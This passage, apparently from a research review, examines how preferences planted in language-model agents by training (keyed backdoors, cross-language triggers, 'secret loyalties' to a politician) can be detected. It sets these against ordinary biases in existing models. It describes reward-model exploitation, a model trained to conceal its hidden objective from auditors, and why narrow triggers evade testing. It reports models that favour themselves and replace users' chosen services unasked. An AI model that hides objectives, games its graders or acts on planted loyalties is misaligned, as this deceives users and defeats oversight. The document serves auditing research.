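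Microsoft researchers found a similar pattern in a model that judges whether an advertisement matches a search. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 700,000 labelled examples. They then changed only the retailer's name in 2,000 real advertisements. On a 100-point scale of predicted relevance, the model scored advertisements naming one large retailer, which the paper calls Retailer A, about 1.5 points above the average for five others.

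Randomly removing half of Retailer A's training examples left its advantage almost unchanged, at about 1.4 points. When Wang and colleagues instead removed half of the examples that rated its advertisements as good or fair, the advantage fell to zero. This fits the shop experiment, where the preference depended on how often the target's name was paired with the right answer. The amount of text about a company may matter less than the mix of answers that training rewards. But the effects are small and come from one training run per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain part of them.

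### A model trained to please its grader

In 2025, Anthropic built a model with a broader habit than a shop preference, to test whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

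The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers to ordinary requests, with the answer that exploited more of the biases marked as better. They held out five biases from this stage, removing examples where any of the five applied or could have applied.

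The test had 100 questions for each of the five trained biases and each of the five held-out ones. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more often. The trained biases covered unrelated habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and recommending films, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of habits. An agent would show a similar result if it learned to favour a company's hotels and then also favoured its car-hire firm.

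However, the model had already learned from the documents what each held-out bias required, so only the tendency to act on the biases carried over. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried biases that the model first met in a news article in its prompt. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer, and the difference could be due to chance. In Anthropic's version, built on a Claude Haiku model, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the hidden-company example, the result would therefore depend on whether the agent had learned from its training data that the car-hire firm belonged to the same owner.

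When the researchers replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less, than it had after reading the documents alone. They suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to copy those answers, including the absence of the bias. In DPO, both answers in a pair usually lacked the bias, so the model learned nothing about it by comparing them. If this is right, the model exploited the held-out biases less partly because of these accidental counterexamples, and not only because of the training method.

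Nobody asked this model to be neutral either, but the test questions gave it reasons to drop the biases. The researchers instructed Claude to write questions where exploiting the bias would be clearly inappropriate. One sample question asked for Python code with standard naming, while the corresponding bias favoured a non-standard style. Such a question is close to a criterion instruction that contradicts the trained habit. But every question was meant to conflict with the bias, so we can't compare the results with those from questions without such a conflict, or calculate how much of the habit the conflicts removed.

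A final round of training taught the model to hide its objective. Afterwards it almost never mentioned reward models under automated questioning, even when the questioner knew about the objective, but it exploited their biases about as often as before. Asking a model about its motives and testing its choices can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. This also makes requests for neutrality harder to interpret, because a model could learn to promise impartiality without changing its choices.

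### The missing tests

The most relevant experiment would reward an agent for choosing one vendor and then give it decisions in another domain. No published experiment appears to have done this. Leaving aside keyed preferences, the studies of products, tools and shops have tried only one of the four challenges, rewording, and only mildly, with new questions and requests that stayed close to the training cases. None of them asked a trained model to be neutral, or tested its preference in a new domain or in a language absent from the planted data.

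For languages, the nearest evidence comes from a study that trained false facts into models. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on false versions of 52 simple facts, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. When 10% of the training statements about these facts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%.

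Churina and colleagues trained the models on English text and asked the questions in both English and Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages. In English the models increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian more of their answers matched neither the correct answer nor the planted one. The training also damaged the models' ability to follow instructions about format, which could account for some of these unclear answers. Slocum and colleagues used documents to train in false beliefs that held up in four other languages, including Russian, so the training method or the size of the model may affect whether a belief carries over to another language.

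How well a planted preference appears to carry over to another language would depend on whether trials without a clear choice are counted. Suppose an agent trained in English to favour Kelto over Varnis stops choosing Varnis when tested in Russian, but often makes no clear choice. The preference would appear to have carried over almost completely if only clear choices were counted, but much of it would appear to be gone if Kelto's share were calculated from all trials.

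The shop experiment would be a good starting point for the missing tests. The models trained on balanced data are nearly ideal controls, since they saw the same products and the same right answers as the models that learned to favour a shop. A researcher could ask both groups to be impartial between shops, have them choose between hotels instead of products, or translate the requests. To compare a preference that came from training with one that came from a prompt, the researcher would also need an untrained model prompted to choose Kelto about as often as the models that learned to favour it.

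With a starting rate of 73% and a control rate of 50%, the difference between 90% and 50% retention is about nine percentage points, which 1,000 test pairs should be enough to detect. The effect of the neutrality request is harder to predict. If the model has in effect learned that Kelto's products tend to be better, the preference would probably survive, like a preference for a hotel chain believed to be the safest. If it has learned only to pick the name, the request might weaken the habit or have no effect.

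## Experiments with preferences trained to appear only under a condition or in one language

The models that learned to favour Kelto showed that preference in ordinary comparisons between equally good products. A keyed preference is harder to find because it appears only when its key is present. The key might be a phrase, a topic, a kind of customer or a language. Suppose an agent favours one hotel chain only when the customer is travelling to a trade fair. It picks the chain in 98% of those bookings and 50% of all others, while a copy without the planted preference picks it in 50% of both.

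A tester who books ordinary holidays without the key sees no preference to challenge. Both p and c are 50%, so retention is undefined. The rate stays at 50% when the tester asks the agent to be neutral, rewords the request or translates it into Chinese, so the agent looks unbiased every time.

A tester may happen to start with a trade fair when the preference was trained to appear only for trade fairs. The preference may then survive a request for impartiality, which leaves the trigger in place, but retention falls to zero when the trip is changed to a beach holiday. An injected preference can behave the same way, because an operator can write "prefer this chain for trade fairs" in the system prompt. A preference that depends on a condition therefore isn't necessarily in the weights.

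Running more tests is a slow way to detect a preference that appears only under a rare condition. If one booking in a hundred involves a trade fair, the agent's overall rate for the chain is about 50.5%. A tester would need roughly 43,000 bookings to distinguish that from an even split at two standard errors, whereas 20 would be plenty if the agent favoured the chain everywhere. Sorting the bookings by purpose of travel would reduce the number needed, but the tester would first have to think of that category.

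The key may also be a good reason to choose the favoured option. If the chain has conference centres, an ordinary model might recommend it to trade-fair visitors too. Measuring the planted part then takes four choice rates:

planted effect = (trained model with key − trained model without key) − (untrained model with key − untrained model without key)

If mentioning a trade fair raises the trained model's rate from 50% to 90% and the untrained model's from 50% to 70%, only 20 points of the trained model's 40-point increase come from the planted preference.

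### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to favour one politician, whom they don't name. When a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to take extreme action. Otherwise, they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. Encouraging extreme action is much more dangerous than favouring a hotel chain, and it isn't a choice between equally good options, but here it depends on a condition in the same way.

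The table shows how often each model displayed the loyalty. The last row is a comparison model trained without counterexamples.

| Model | Right condition and politician | Condition missing | Different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no counterexamples | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

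A language model did the counting. Its labels matched the researchers' in 45 of 50 sampled conversations, and all five errors were false positives. The 19% figure is probably the least reliable, and Lamerton and Roger think the true rate may be closer to 13%.

The comparison model's loyalty spread mainly to similar politicians. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. It also appeared in 39% of conversations where an extreme user wanted to act *against* the favoured politician, so the model seems to have learned to respond to extreme talk about the politician rather than to help the politician. A tester who compared the politician only with close allies could miss much of the effect, because the model might favour the allies too.

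Models with no planted loyalty sometimes looked loyal too. In another test, an auditing program given both the politician and the condition played angry supporters in 20 conversations with each model. The researchers saw the loyalty in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so this doesn't show that training made the model less loyal. Still, a loyal-looking reply to an extreme user is poor evidence of planted loyalty unless an untrained copy has been tested with the same user.

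Comparing politicians gave a clearer result. Auditors with full knowledge asked the 7-billion-parameter model the same kinds of question about different politicians. They found the loyalty in 18% of trials for the politician it was trained to favor and in 4 to 8% for four others. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about could barely tell the trained models from untrained ones.

### Whether a key survives paraphrase

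A preference trained to appear under a condition may depend more on the condition's meaning than on its exact words. A language model converts text into internal features, and sentences with similar meanings tend to produce similar features. For example, "I'm exhibiting at a trade fair" and "my company has a stand at the expo" share almost no words, but both could activate a feature for trade fairs. Training on many wordings of the condition should also strengthen this dependence on meaning. If the condition is a meaningless string of letters, it has no paraphrase, so the preference has to depend on the letters themselves.

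A paraphrase that only partly reproduces the key can still preserve much of the preference. In the earlier toy model, suppose the preference depends entirely on the key (b = 0, w = 4), so the agent picks brand A 98% of the time when k = 1. If a paraphrase activates the feature at half strength, the log-odds are 2 and the agent still picks A 88% of the time, a retention of 79%. At a quarter strength, the rate is 73% and retention is 48%.

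Lamerton and Roger's results give some support to the idea that keys can depend on meaning. Their condition had no fixed wording. A different language model wrote the test conversations, which used kinds of user, writing styles and patterns of escalation that were absent from training. The loyalty still appeared about 70% of the time, so the models can't have relied on memorised sentences alone.

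However, the loyalty was less reliable when the auditing program presented the condition. Three other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model showed it in 56 to 65% of the written test conversations but in only 3 of 60 conversations with the program. The loyalty may have depended on the style or course of the conversation as well as its meaning, or the program may have played its part unconvincingly. Lamerton and Roger suspect that training produced an especially narrow behaviour. They didn't test this directly by rewording conversations that had activated the loyalty while keeping their meaning the same.

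Triggers made of fixed words can also work when some of the wording changes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced research towards a scanner for models with planted triggers. According to The Hacker News's summary (2026), one finding was that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate the behaviour. These variants resemble the trigger's wording, so they don't show that a sentence with the same meaning but different words would activate it.

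How exact a key is can depend on when training stops. Lamerton and Roger trained another model to give a set reply to one fixed sentence, and it learned to do so essentially every time. Partway through training, it also gave the reply to as many as 21% of inputs without the sentence, but that share later fell to 1%.

If a preference disappears when a tester rewords a task, the new version may have dropped the condition that triggers it. If the preference disappears under one rewording but survives another, the difference between the two may help identify that condition. The tester can then restore or replace one detail at a time, such as a trade fair, a city or a customer's job, and check whether the same changes affect a model that wasn't trained to have the preference.

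### When planted behaviour crosses languages

Translation is an extreme form of paraphrase, since it keeps the meaning and replaces nearly every word. Translation tests provided some of the best evidence in 2024 that a key can depend on meaning. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted behaviours in one or two languages and tested them in twelve. They mainly used the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. In one experiment, the key was the sentence "I like this topic" at the end of a request, translated into the language of each test.

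The planted behaviour in that experiment was a short hateful reply in English. After He and colleagues planted it in Portuguese and Vietnamese, it appeared in 71% of tests on average, and in more than 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. In GPT-4o, a much stronger model, planted behaviours had an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages.

Another experiment planted a behaviour closer to a product preference, which was to mention Pan American Airways in answers to requests that contained the key. The behaviour was planted in Spanish and Indonesian. It appeared more than 95% of the time in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but carried over poorly to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. None of those five is on He and colleagues' list of BLOOM's original training languages.

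The hateful reply carried over to Russian almost perfectly, but the airline's name did not. The hateful reply was the same English sentence in every language, whereas the answers about the airline were supposed to be in the language of the request. BLOOM may have detected the key in Russian requests but had difficulty producing the planted answer in Russian. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also used different pairs of training languages.

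The success rates alone don't show whether the model responds to the meaning of the sentence at the end of a request or would react to any stray remark there. They are also limited evidence of a preference, because a model that mentions an airline might not choose it over an equally good rival.

Later work found much larger differences between models. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, trained three models to rate how toxic a text is, but to rate harmless sentences as toxic when a key was present. They trained this behavior in one of six languages at a time and tested it in all six. When the key was a rare string of letters that stayed the same in every language, the average success rates were 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya.

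Those averages include tests in the language used for planting. Separating these tests from the rest, using the individual results that Beniwal and colleagues report, makes the contrast sharper:

| Model | Same language as the planted data | The other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 11% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 1% |

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared representations. Multilingual models form similar internal representations of text with similar meanings, even in different languages, so a link learned in English can also affect Spanish. The amount of transfer seems to depend on the model's design and the mix of languages in its pretraining. The three models differ in both, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

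Transfer also depended on which language the behaviour was planted in. When the researchers planted it in Gemma in English, it appeared in 93% of Hindi tests. When they planted it in Hindi, it appeared in 87% of Hindi tests but in under 2% of tests in every other language. A tester who switches from Hindi to English could therefore see a strong preference disappear even though it is still in the weights.

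If a preference disappears when the language changes, that is therefore weak evidence against planting, especially if the model's transfer between those languages is unknown. A preference that persists is only weak evidence for planting, because Slocum and colleagues' prompted beliefs also survived translation. The result can also depend on how the tester translates the task. Translation may remove a key that is a code or an odd phrase, while a key that depends on meaning may need translation to work. It is safer to test both a version that leaves names, codes and unusual phrases unchanged and one that translates everything possible.

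### When the language is the key

A planted preference can also depend on the language a user writes in. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to misbehave only in response to one chosen language. With Llama-3.1-8B, they tested seven languages on two tasks, sorting news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. The model gave the planted wrong answer in at least 96% of tests in the chosen language. Its accuracy in English stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

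This doesn't contradict the earlier findings. The remaining training data paired English requests with correct answers, and these counterexamples narrowed the behaviour. The clean data used by He et al. didn't narrow the effect of their key sentence, because it included no examples of that sentence being ignored in other languages.

In another test, Wang and colleagues used general-knowledge questions to plant a response in a chat version of Llama, with French, German or Italian as the key. In those languages, the response appeared in 97 to 98% of tests on general-knowledge questions, 70 to 74% on school science questions, and only 4 to 6% on questions about how everyday physical objects work. The response therefore depended on the kind of question as well as the language, which was the intended key.

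They then built a version meant to work on any task. It raised the average success rate by up to 37 points in some conditions, but for Llama with Italian as the key, the average across six tasks fell from 29% to 23%. A tester who changes both the language and the task could therefore miss a preference tied to one language, even after finding the right language.

If a preference appears only in German, a tester who starts in English won't see it until they switch to German. If they start in German, they will see a strong preference that disappears in English, and they could mistake it for an injected one. Retention hides this difference because it assumes that the first test shows the preference. Reporting the choice rate separately for each language, with a control in each, avoids the problem.

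A tester can list every language an agent supports, but not every phrase or customer that might trigger a preference. If it supports 30 languages and the preference appears in only one, testing three at random gives a 10% chance of finding it, but testing all 30 on the right kind of task is feasible. A difference between languages still wouldn't prove that someone planted the preference, since ordinary training can leave preferences that vary by language, and a German hotel listing may contain promotional text that the English version lacks.

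### Whether a planter would want breadth or narrowness

Someone who plants a preference has to decide how often it should appear. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes the range of situations that activate a loyalty from the range of actions the model may then take. A preference for one hotel chain could apply to every booking or only to bookings for trade fairs, but the action would be the same in both cases. A model that decides for itself how to help a politician has a much wider range of actions.

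A broad preference has the advantage of affecting more choices. Over a million bookings between equally good hotels, an agent that picks the chain 98% of the time gives the chain about 480,000 extra bookings. If the preference applies only to the 1% of trips that involve trade fairs, the gain is about 4,800. Someone who plants a narrow preference also has to predict which situations will matter. If real customers describe their trips differently from the training examples, the preference may hardly ever appear.

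A broad loyalty also has no fixed trigger, so it may escape detection methods that search for a small change to the input that reliably produces a suspicious output. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes loyalties with broad activation, broad actions or both as the most worrying, particularly if AI systems train their successors and can pass the loyalty on.

But people can notice a broad preference without looking for it. The agent that favours its chain everywhere would fail an ordinary test of 20 matched bookings. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a developer's own tests may reveal even a keyed behaviour if its key occurs too often. A narrow preference may also last longer through later training, because training on balanced tasks without the key can remove a general preference without affecting a keyed one.

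Training a preference into a model can also produce a broader preference than intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of someone who tries to make a model favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments generally, which would be easy to notice. Its author sees little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle and cites Lamerton and Roger's models among the successes. Their main models did stay narrow, but their comparison model's loyalty spread to similar politicians, so a narrow result isn't guaranteed.

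The training data may reveal either kind. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a broad loyalty would need more planted data than a simple trigger, giving filters more chances to catch it. Its argument that each example would also look more suspicious is weaker, because researchers have transmitted a liking for a country through data from which they had removed every overt reference to it. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they trained took much longer to learn than the fixed sentence and reply. They attribute this to the loyalty's more complex behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how much a broader trigger slows learning.

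Training the loyalty to appear only under a narrow condition didn't hide it in the training data. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100 training conversations. Planted conversations made up 5 of the 7 with the highest rating in one dataset, 3 of 5 in a second and 1 of 3 in a third. These are small numbers, and calls for political violence are much easier to recognise than the product comparisons that taught models to favour Kelto.

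A planter could also choose a preference that is broad but weak. An agent that picked the planter's chain 50.48% of the time in all conditions would gain the chain the same 4,800 bookings as the trade-fair preference, and random testing would need about as many trials to find either one. Testers could expose the trade-fair preference with 20 trade-fair bookings, but no condition would make the weak one obvious. The weak preference would be hard to plant precisely, though, and ordinary changes to the model could easily shift its choices by a larger amount.

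It is unclear how much of this choice someone planting a preference has in practice. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* provides small research models with a harmless soft-drink preference. In some, the preference stays dormant until a particular internal state is active, while others show it whenever a relevant topic comes up. Simple, broad preferences like this are clearly possible. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it remains an open question whether current methods can produce a loyalty in which the model judges for itself when and how to act.

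Whether a broad or narrow preference works better also depends on the goal of whoever plants it. A hotel chain earns money from volume, so a preference that appears once in a hundred bookings may not be worth the risk. A government trying to influence a few officials could lose almost nothing by making its preference narrow. Tests on ordinary shopping tasks are therefore more likely to find the hotel chain's preference than the government's.

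## Audits of existing models told to be neutral

Audits of ordinary models can help a tester judge how unusual it is for an agent to keep favouring one hotel chain after being asked to be impartial. These models have strong preferences among newspapers, shops and cloud providers, and as far as anyone knows, nobody planted these preferences. If they also survive requests for neutrality, survival alone is no reason to suspect that someone planted the agent's preference.

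### News stories and Amazon sellers

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had twelve models act as news editors. Most were small, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The stories came from AllSides, a website that collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read all three articles and chose the one it would publish, judging by journalistic standards.

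In one version of the test, the researchers hid the names of the news outlets. Showing the names changed the models' choices substantially, and most of the larger models moved towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, models still tended to select right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so the names affected choices independently of the articles' content.

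Khan and colleagues then told the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources and to focus solely on the quality of the article. The instruction barely reduced the preference, and sometimes the models chose left-leaning and centrist articles more often. The test with hidden names is a good control because it shows what a model chooses from the text alone. Measured against that control, retention was roughly 100%, and above 100% where the preference grew.

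The instruction asked for neutrality but also defined quality as giving a well-rounded view and backing up claims with evidence, which makes it partly a criterion instruction. This criterion is open to interpretation, so a model that associates the BBC with careful reporting could treat the name itself as evidence of quality and still be following the instruction as best it could. Under the ordinary prompt, the model had already been told that a good article should be unbiased, so the extra sentence added little.

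The same researchers got a different result when models had to choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time with no guidance and 70% of the time when told to choose on price. Telling it to choose on delivery speed raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. Khan and colleagues see no conflict between the two results, because they were trying to make models ignore their own preferences in the news test and to steer them towards a stated goal in the Amazon test.

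That is reasonable, but the tests also differ in other ways. Most Amazon sellers are obscure, so the models probably had little existing preference for any of them. Price can also be read off the page, whereas journalistic quality has to be judged. The Amazon result therefore shows that a clear criterion can redirect a model's choices, but not that it would remove a preference for a famous seller. GPT-4.1 Nano still passed over the cheapest seller 30% of the time, perhaps partly because delivery charges can make the lowest listed price a worse deal.

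Khan and colleagues also looked for the source of the news preference. In ten large collections of training text, they counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News appeared in many of these documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. Two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterward also had markedly different preferences. Exposure to an outlet's name isn't enough to explain the preference, though the outlet's reputation in the training text may still matter.

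### Matched search results

Song and colleagues, who used invented shops to show that training can create a preference, also audited twelve existing agents, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents ran web searches to answer 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers, and could select any number of results from lists of up to ten.

Real search results differ in quality, so a website may do well simply because its listings are better. To control for this, the researchers had a language model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the website's name. They then compared results from different websites only when those results met the same requirements. They also ran every rotation of each list, so each result appeared once in every position.

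From these comparisons, they estimated a rating β for each website, with the average website at 0. They converted the rating into a preference score, which predicts how much more often an agent will select a website's result than a matched result from the average website:

score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The three terms in the denominator correspond to the three possible outcomes: the agent selects only this website's result, selects only the other one, or treats both the same way. ν sets how common ties are, meaning cases where the agent treats both the same way. With β = 0.5 and ν = 2, for example, the score is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Estimating all the ratings together keeps a website from looking popular just because it mostly appeared alongside unpopular ones.

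All twelve agents favoured some websites and avoided others in every domain. All of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. For the four most common websites in each domain, the median score was +15 points when an agent favoured a website and −18 when an agent avoided one.

Agents from different companies mostly agreed. For ten of these twelve common websites, no agent favoured the site while another avoided it. This counts against the idea that someone planted the preferences by compromising a single developer. Someone could still have planted text on the public web that many developers collected, but shared ordinary training data would explain the agreement just as well.

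An agent's preference for a website could also lead it to select a worse result. Song and colleagues paired results that differed by exactly one requirement and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, agents selected the worse one a median of 68% of the time across agents and domains. They did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when the agent neither clearly favoured nor avoided either website.

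Text in a listing can have a similar effect. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built shopping tasks in which one product met every requirement and the others each missed one. They then added a persuasive cue to one of the weaker products, such as a claim of more than 10,000 sales in the past month. Agents based on GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the product with the cue, even though they could identify the best one when there was no cue. An auditor who sees an agent choose a worse product therefore can't tell whether the cause is in the model's weights or in the listing.

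Swapping website names helps to separate these explanations. Song and colleagues showed agents the same two matched items twice, once with the original websites and once with the websites exchanged. A favoured shop's name raised a product's selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the agent. The effect was smaller for accommodation and papers, but it was positive for every agent. The titles and descriptions stayed the same, so claims in them can't explain the effect.

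### Telling an agent that the shop doesn't matter

Many of the listings in these tests gave no price, even when the customer had set a limit. Some agents reasoned that a favoured shop usually has low prices. Song and colleagues tried three corrections on five models, using matched pairs of products from a favoured and an avoided shop. They added the same acceptable price to both listings, stated in the system prompt that the shop had no relation to the price, or stated that the avoided shop was usually cheap.

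The table gives the original choice rate for the favoured shop, followed by retention under each change. The retention figures are based on the assumption that a model with no preference would choose each shop half the time.

| Model | Favoured shop chosen | Same price added to both | Told the shop is unrelated to price | Told the avoided shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 79% | 94% | 9% |
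| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 84% | 102% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 48% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 94% | 103% | 52% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 25% | 100% | 69% |

Telling the models that the shop was unrelated to price changed their choice rates by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap lowered the favoured shop's rate by 7.4 to 22.5 points. The control may not be exactly 50%, because the products in each pair still differed in their descriptions. This hardly affects the retention figures near 100% but matters a lot for GPT-5.4 nano's 9%, because its initial preference was weak.

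Both sentences are statements of fact about shops, and neither fits neatly into the categories of challenge. The statement that the shop is unrelated to price is close to a neutrality request, because it gives the model something to disregard but nothing to replace it. The statement that the avoided shop is usually cheap gives the model a new reason to choose that shop, so it may add a second preference that partly cancels the first.

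Qwen3.5-27B's results support this reading. When both products had the same price, the model kept 94% of its preference, so a mistaken guess about price can't have been the main cause. Yet telling the model that the avoided shop was usually cheap removed about half of the preference. If this worked only by correcting a belief about price, it should have had little effect. The model may have treated the statement more like a recommendation. A researcher could check this by making the same statement about one of two shops the model has no preference between, and seeing whether a preference appears.

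In the test with equal prices, both products met the customer's price limit and the same other requirements, so these criteria didn't determine which one to choose. The models still chose the favoured shop in 59 to 94% of cases, which shows their preference affecting the choice where the criteria allowed either option, as it did with the invented shops.

### Cloud providers in generated code

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested seven models from 2024 on 17,014 programming requests that could involve an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud storage. In some requests, the model had to write new code and could choose any provider. In others, the user supplied code that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it or make some other change.

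When models wrote new code, they relied heavily on a few providers. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition answers. When models worked on a user's code, they sometimes replaced the service it used without being asked. In one case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fix a program built on IBM's translation service, and the model rewrote it to use Google's. Such replacements occurred in 2.0% of answers on average.

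Zhang and colleagues then tried seven prompts that might reduce the bias. For existing code, they used 200 requests per model and aimed for half to be ones known to trigger replacements, so the starting rate in the table is far above 2%. The rates are averages over the seven models.

| Addition to the system prompt | Answers that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
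| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 43.6% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% |
| Use the named service from the named provider | 10.0% |

Replacements rose with the prompt to be fair, but they rose about as much with the prompt to answer quickly, which doesn't mention fairness. The increase may therefore come not from the request for fairness but from something the two tests shared, such as having an extra system prompt or rerunning requests chosen for their earlier results.

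The seventh prompt applied only to new code and asked for five versions using different services. Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. This prompt lowered the average index from 0.86 to 0.76, while the request for fairness left it at about 0.87. But asking for five services forces variety regardless of what the model prefers. If the user then asked for the best of the five, the model might return to its original preference.

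The prompt naming the service was the most effective for existing code. It is the most extreme kind of criterion instruction because it gives the model the answer, yet one answer in ten used a different service. Some of these replacements may not have come from favouring a provider. Replacements were most common in data visualization, where models sometimes swapped a paid service for a simpler Python library.

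### A preference that depends on the model's name

Models also tend to favour themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match each word in a list with one of two names, such as GPT and Gemini. Half the words were positive, such as "love", and half were negative, such as "war". A model showed self-preference if it matched its own name with positive words and its rival's with negative ones.

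On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o did this for 98% of words when the rival was Gemini. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Without a prompt naming it, the model apparently didn't know which model it was. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

Lehr and colleagues then added a line to the system prompt giving the model a name. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 94.3% of words when the line identified it as ChatGPT. When the line falsely identified it as Gemini, it favoured Gemini for almost all words and GPT for only 0.2%. GPT-4o also favoured an invented model called Kingo when told that it was Kingo, a preference it can't have learned in training.

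But the prompt only gave the model a name, without telling it to favour anyone. The prompt determined whom the model favoured, but the general tendency to favour whatever it identifies with seems to come from training. In another test, the researchers replaced the two names with pronouns, such as "me" and "they", and used no system prompt. GPT-4o still matched the self-referring pronouns with positive words 99.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 78% of the time.

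The researchers repeated the test of names with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, its preference for GPT fell from 94.3% to 83.5%, so it kept about 74% of its preference above the 53% control rate. When told it was Gemini, it still favoured Gemini almost every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, under its true name, went from 98.9% to 98.7%. GPT-4o also refused the task 65 times, which it hadn't done without the instruction, so counting only completed answers somewhat understates the instruction's effect.

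The same thing happened in more realistic decisions. Models rated job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots powered by one model or the other. The differences in ratings were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but consistent. From the ratings, Lehr and colleagues estimated that the option linked to the model's assigned identity would win 66.1% of comparisons, and 64.9% when the model was asked to be neutral. If the control is an even split, about 93% of the preference remained after the request.

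Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't simply playing a role, since a role-playing model should have adopted the neutral role when asked. The flight experiments weaken this argument. Several models kept recommending sponsored flights after a customer asked them to act as an independent adviser, even though their preference came from an instruction attached to their role. So a model that stays biased when asked to be neutral may still be playing a role. The pronoun results are better evidence because the models had no assigned role in that test.

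Self-preference is also evidence against the idea that injected preferences are easier to remove. Clearing the system prompt eliminated GPT-4o's preference for the name GPT, so by that test the preference was injected. Yet most of it survived a request for neutrality. The system prompt hadn't told GPT-4o to favour GPT, so the request had no such instruction to cancel. An operator's prompt that merely introduces an agent as a hotel chain's own assistant might likewise create a preference for the chain that mostly survives a request for neutrality.

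### Why a criterion does more than a request to be fair

A request to be fair leaves the model to decide what is fair. A model that has learned that Walmart's products are usually good value can therefore comply and still choose Walmart, like the agent that believed one hotel chain was the safest. An instruction that names a criterion gives the model something else to base the choice on, such as the price in the listing. This can work even if the model cannot recognise its own preference.

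This explanation doesn't depend on where the preference came from, and the flight experiments suggest that origin isn't the reason for the pattern. In those experiments, the preference for sponsors came from the system prompt, yet a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight reduced it far more than a request for independent advice did. A tester who finds that a criterion works better than a request for fairness therefore learns something about instructions, but little about where the preference came from.

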